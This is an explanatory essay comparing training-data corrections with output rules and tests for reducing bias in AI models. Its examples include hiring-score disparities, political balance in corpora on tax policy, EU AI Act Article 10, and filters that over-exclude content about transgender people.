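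Removing biased examples is unlikely to fully remove a stereotype about nurses, because a model can also learn it from sentences about hospital wards and caring work, or from its pretraining data if the developer corrects only the fine-tuning data.

An output rule might forbid a model to infer someone's sex from their job. The developer could add this rule to the model's instructions, and the model might then write "they" instead of "she". A tester could check this with a few hundred prompts in an afternoon.

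Suppose a hospital uses the same model to score applicants for a nursing job from 0 to 100. Anna and Adam submit CVs that are identical except for their names, and the model gives Anna 78 and Adam 72. If the hospital interviews everyone who scores above 75, only Anna gets an interview. The model passes the test even though it treats the two applicants differently, because its output is a number and contains no pronouns.

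A tester could find this bias by swapping the names on many CVs and comparing the scores, but this is also an output test that someone has to think of running. In the EU, the company that sells the scoring tool would also have to examine the data behind it. Article 10 does not specify how far this duty extends to the pretraining data of a model the company bought from someone else. The Act does require a written agreement under which the supplier provides the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

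### A question about tax policy

Suppose a user asks a model whether the government should raise the top rate of income tax. A developer who wants a neutral answer could train the model on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, but the answer could still be slanted.

A corpus can have equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents overall but still be unbalanced on a particular topic. Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning documents more often dealt with taxation, and left-leaning ones with subjects such as renewable energy and housing. If a corpus has 1,000 partisan documents on each side, and 300 of the right-leaning ones but only 100 of the left-leaning ones are about tax, three-quarters of its partisan documents on tax lean right.

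The developer also needs a classifier to find the partisan documents. Ceron and colleagues tested classifiers that recognised about half of the left-leaning news articles and 70% of the right-leaning ones. In a corpus with 2,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning documents, such a classifier would find 1,000 of the left-leaning documents and 700 of the right-leaning ones. If the developer deleted 300 of the left-leaning documents it found to make these counts equal, the corpus would still contain 1,700 left-leaning documents and 1,000 right-leaning ones.

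Even a perfectly balanced corpus would not teach a model to write balanced answers. If half of the documents argue for a tax rise and half argue against it, the model could learn to write a one-sided essay for either side. Its answers might be neutral on average while each user got a slanted one. Post-training could then push the model towards one side, because the raters who compare its answers have political views.

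An output rule suits this question better because it is easier to specify an answer that gives the main arguments on both sides than to find the right mix of millions of documents. The developer can put this requirement in the model's instructions or train the model on examples of such answers, then test the model with paired requests for and against the tax rise.

But a model that passes can still be slanted in other tasks. Suppose a politician's office asks it to summarise 200 letters about the tax, half of them in favour, and the summary quotes six supporters and two opponents. Each quotation may be accurate, and nobody asked the model for its opinion, but the politician will get a false impression of how the letters were divided. To detect this, a tester would have to compare summaries with letters whose balance is known.

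### Whether data changes treat the cause

Supporters of changing the data often argue that it treats the cause of bias, while output rules treat only the symptom. This argument depends on four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Removing biased examples assumes that training data causes the bias. Data is clearly a major cause, since experiments that changed it sometimes changed the bias. But developers also introduce bias through the goals they choose and through post-training. Bias in the data also has causes of its own, such as poor access to doctors, which deleting medical records does not improve.

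The argument also depends on developers being able to find the training data responsible for the bias. Attribution methods found such data very well for word embeddings, but the evidence for language models is much weaker. Safety classifiers were better than attribution at finding unsafe conversations.

Changing the data also assumes that a model trained on corrected data will be less biased. This held for small models pretrained on gender-swapped text, but fine-tuning larger models on corrected text did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests. Deletion is especially unreliable because the model can learn the same bias from the remaining examples.

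Some corrections to the data may also conceal a bias instead of removing it. Görge and colleagues cite research in which swapping words in a pretrained model's data often had this effect. If so, editing the data, like regulating outputs, can leave the underlying bias in place.

Finally, the argument depends on output rules leaving the model's underlying associations unchanged. This is true if the developer complies by adding a guardrail or new instructions, but post-training changes the model's weights. Developers who rewrite thousands of example answers to meet a neutrality rule are changing both the data and the model. For toxic text, Li and colleagues found that such later corrections worked better on a model trained on some abusive posts than on one trained on none.

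The argument for changing the data is therefore strongest when a classifier is trained on a closed dataset with a known fault, such as D3M's face photographs, or when labels are wrong. It is weak for a large language model that has finished pretraining, because developers can seldom find all the relevant text and rarely retrain from scratch.

### Whether only outputs matter

The opposite argument is that regulators should test outputs and leave the data to developers, because only outputs affect people. That premise is mostly correct. A biased corpus on a company's servers doesn't affect job applicants unless a model trained on it is used to screen them. In the exceptions, such as when a public dataset labels someone's photograph with a slur, the harm comes from the dataset itself rather than from model bias.

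The weak step is from "only outputs affect people" to "it is enough to test outputs". Let s be the share of real use that resembles the tests. The average bias people encounter is then

$$B = s\,B_{\text{tested}} + (1-s)\,B_{\text{untested}}$$

Suppose the gap between two groups is 20 percentage points in all uses, and a developer uses post-training to reduce it to 2 points on prompts like those in the tests. If such prompts make up a tenth of real use and the gap elsewhere stays the same, the average gap falls only to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.2 points. Post-training may also reduce the gap on other prompts, which would lower the average further. But Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on different bias tests often had little relation to one another, so an improvement on one test may not carry over to others.

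Output tests also cannot always identify the source of a problem, such as a skin cancer model's reliance on rulers in photographs. Examining the data could reveal this before the model misses a cancer, and the developer could then add ruler-free photographs from the cancer clinic.

Outputs can also become training data. If an employer trains next year's hiring software on the people this year's software selected, a small bias can grow. Article 10 specifically addresses systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. Even someone who cares only about outputs therefore has a reason to examine the data.

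The argument still offers a good standard for success, which is whether the model treats people better. A developer who has balanced a corpus has not yet shown this, and Article 10 would be of little use if companies met it only by balancing the number of examples in their data.

### Using both, and the risk to the same groups

The approaches work best when each is used to correct the other's errors. When OpenAI's image filter skewed pictures of CEOs, the company needed to examine both the pictures and the data. Output tests alone would have revealed the problem but not its source, and an audit of the captions would have understated the problem.

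A company building a hiring tool could do the same. It could check the labels and how well each group is represented before training, then compare the tool's scores for matched CVs afterwards. If the scores differed, it could search the data for the cause, correct it, retrain the tool and repeat the test on new CVs. Article 10 supports part of this process because its requirements also cover testing data. For systems that involve no training, they cover only testing data.

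But data changes and output controls can share a fault. Word lists and guardrails both tend to flag text about transgender people more often than text about cisgender people, so a word list may delete harmless pages about transgender people before training, and a guardrail may block harmless answers about them later. The second error makes the first harder to notice, because when a user gets no useful answer about transgender health care, the model may lack the knowledge or the guardrail may have blocked a good answer.

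Chinese rules make this kind of double exclusion easy. An earlier set listed 31 risks that applied to both training text and generated content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. If officials classify a group's writing as harmful, developers must keep it out of the corpus and stop the model from producing anything like it.

Developers elsewhere can cause the same exclusion by accident if they use similar classifiers to filter training data and to screen outputs. They can check for this by asking the model harmless questions about each group with the output guardrail on and off. If the answers are good only with the guardrail off, the guardrail is causing the problem. If the answers are poor both times, developers should look at what the data filters removed.
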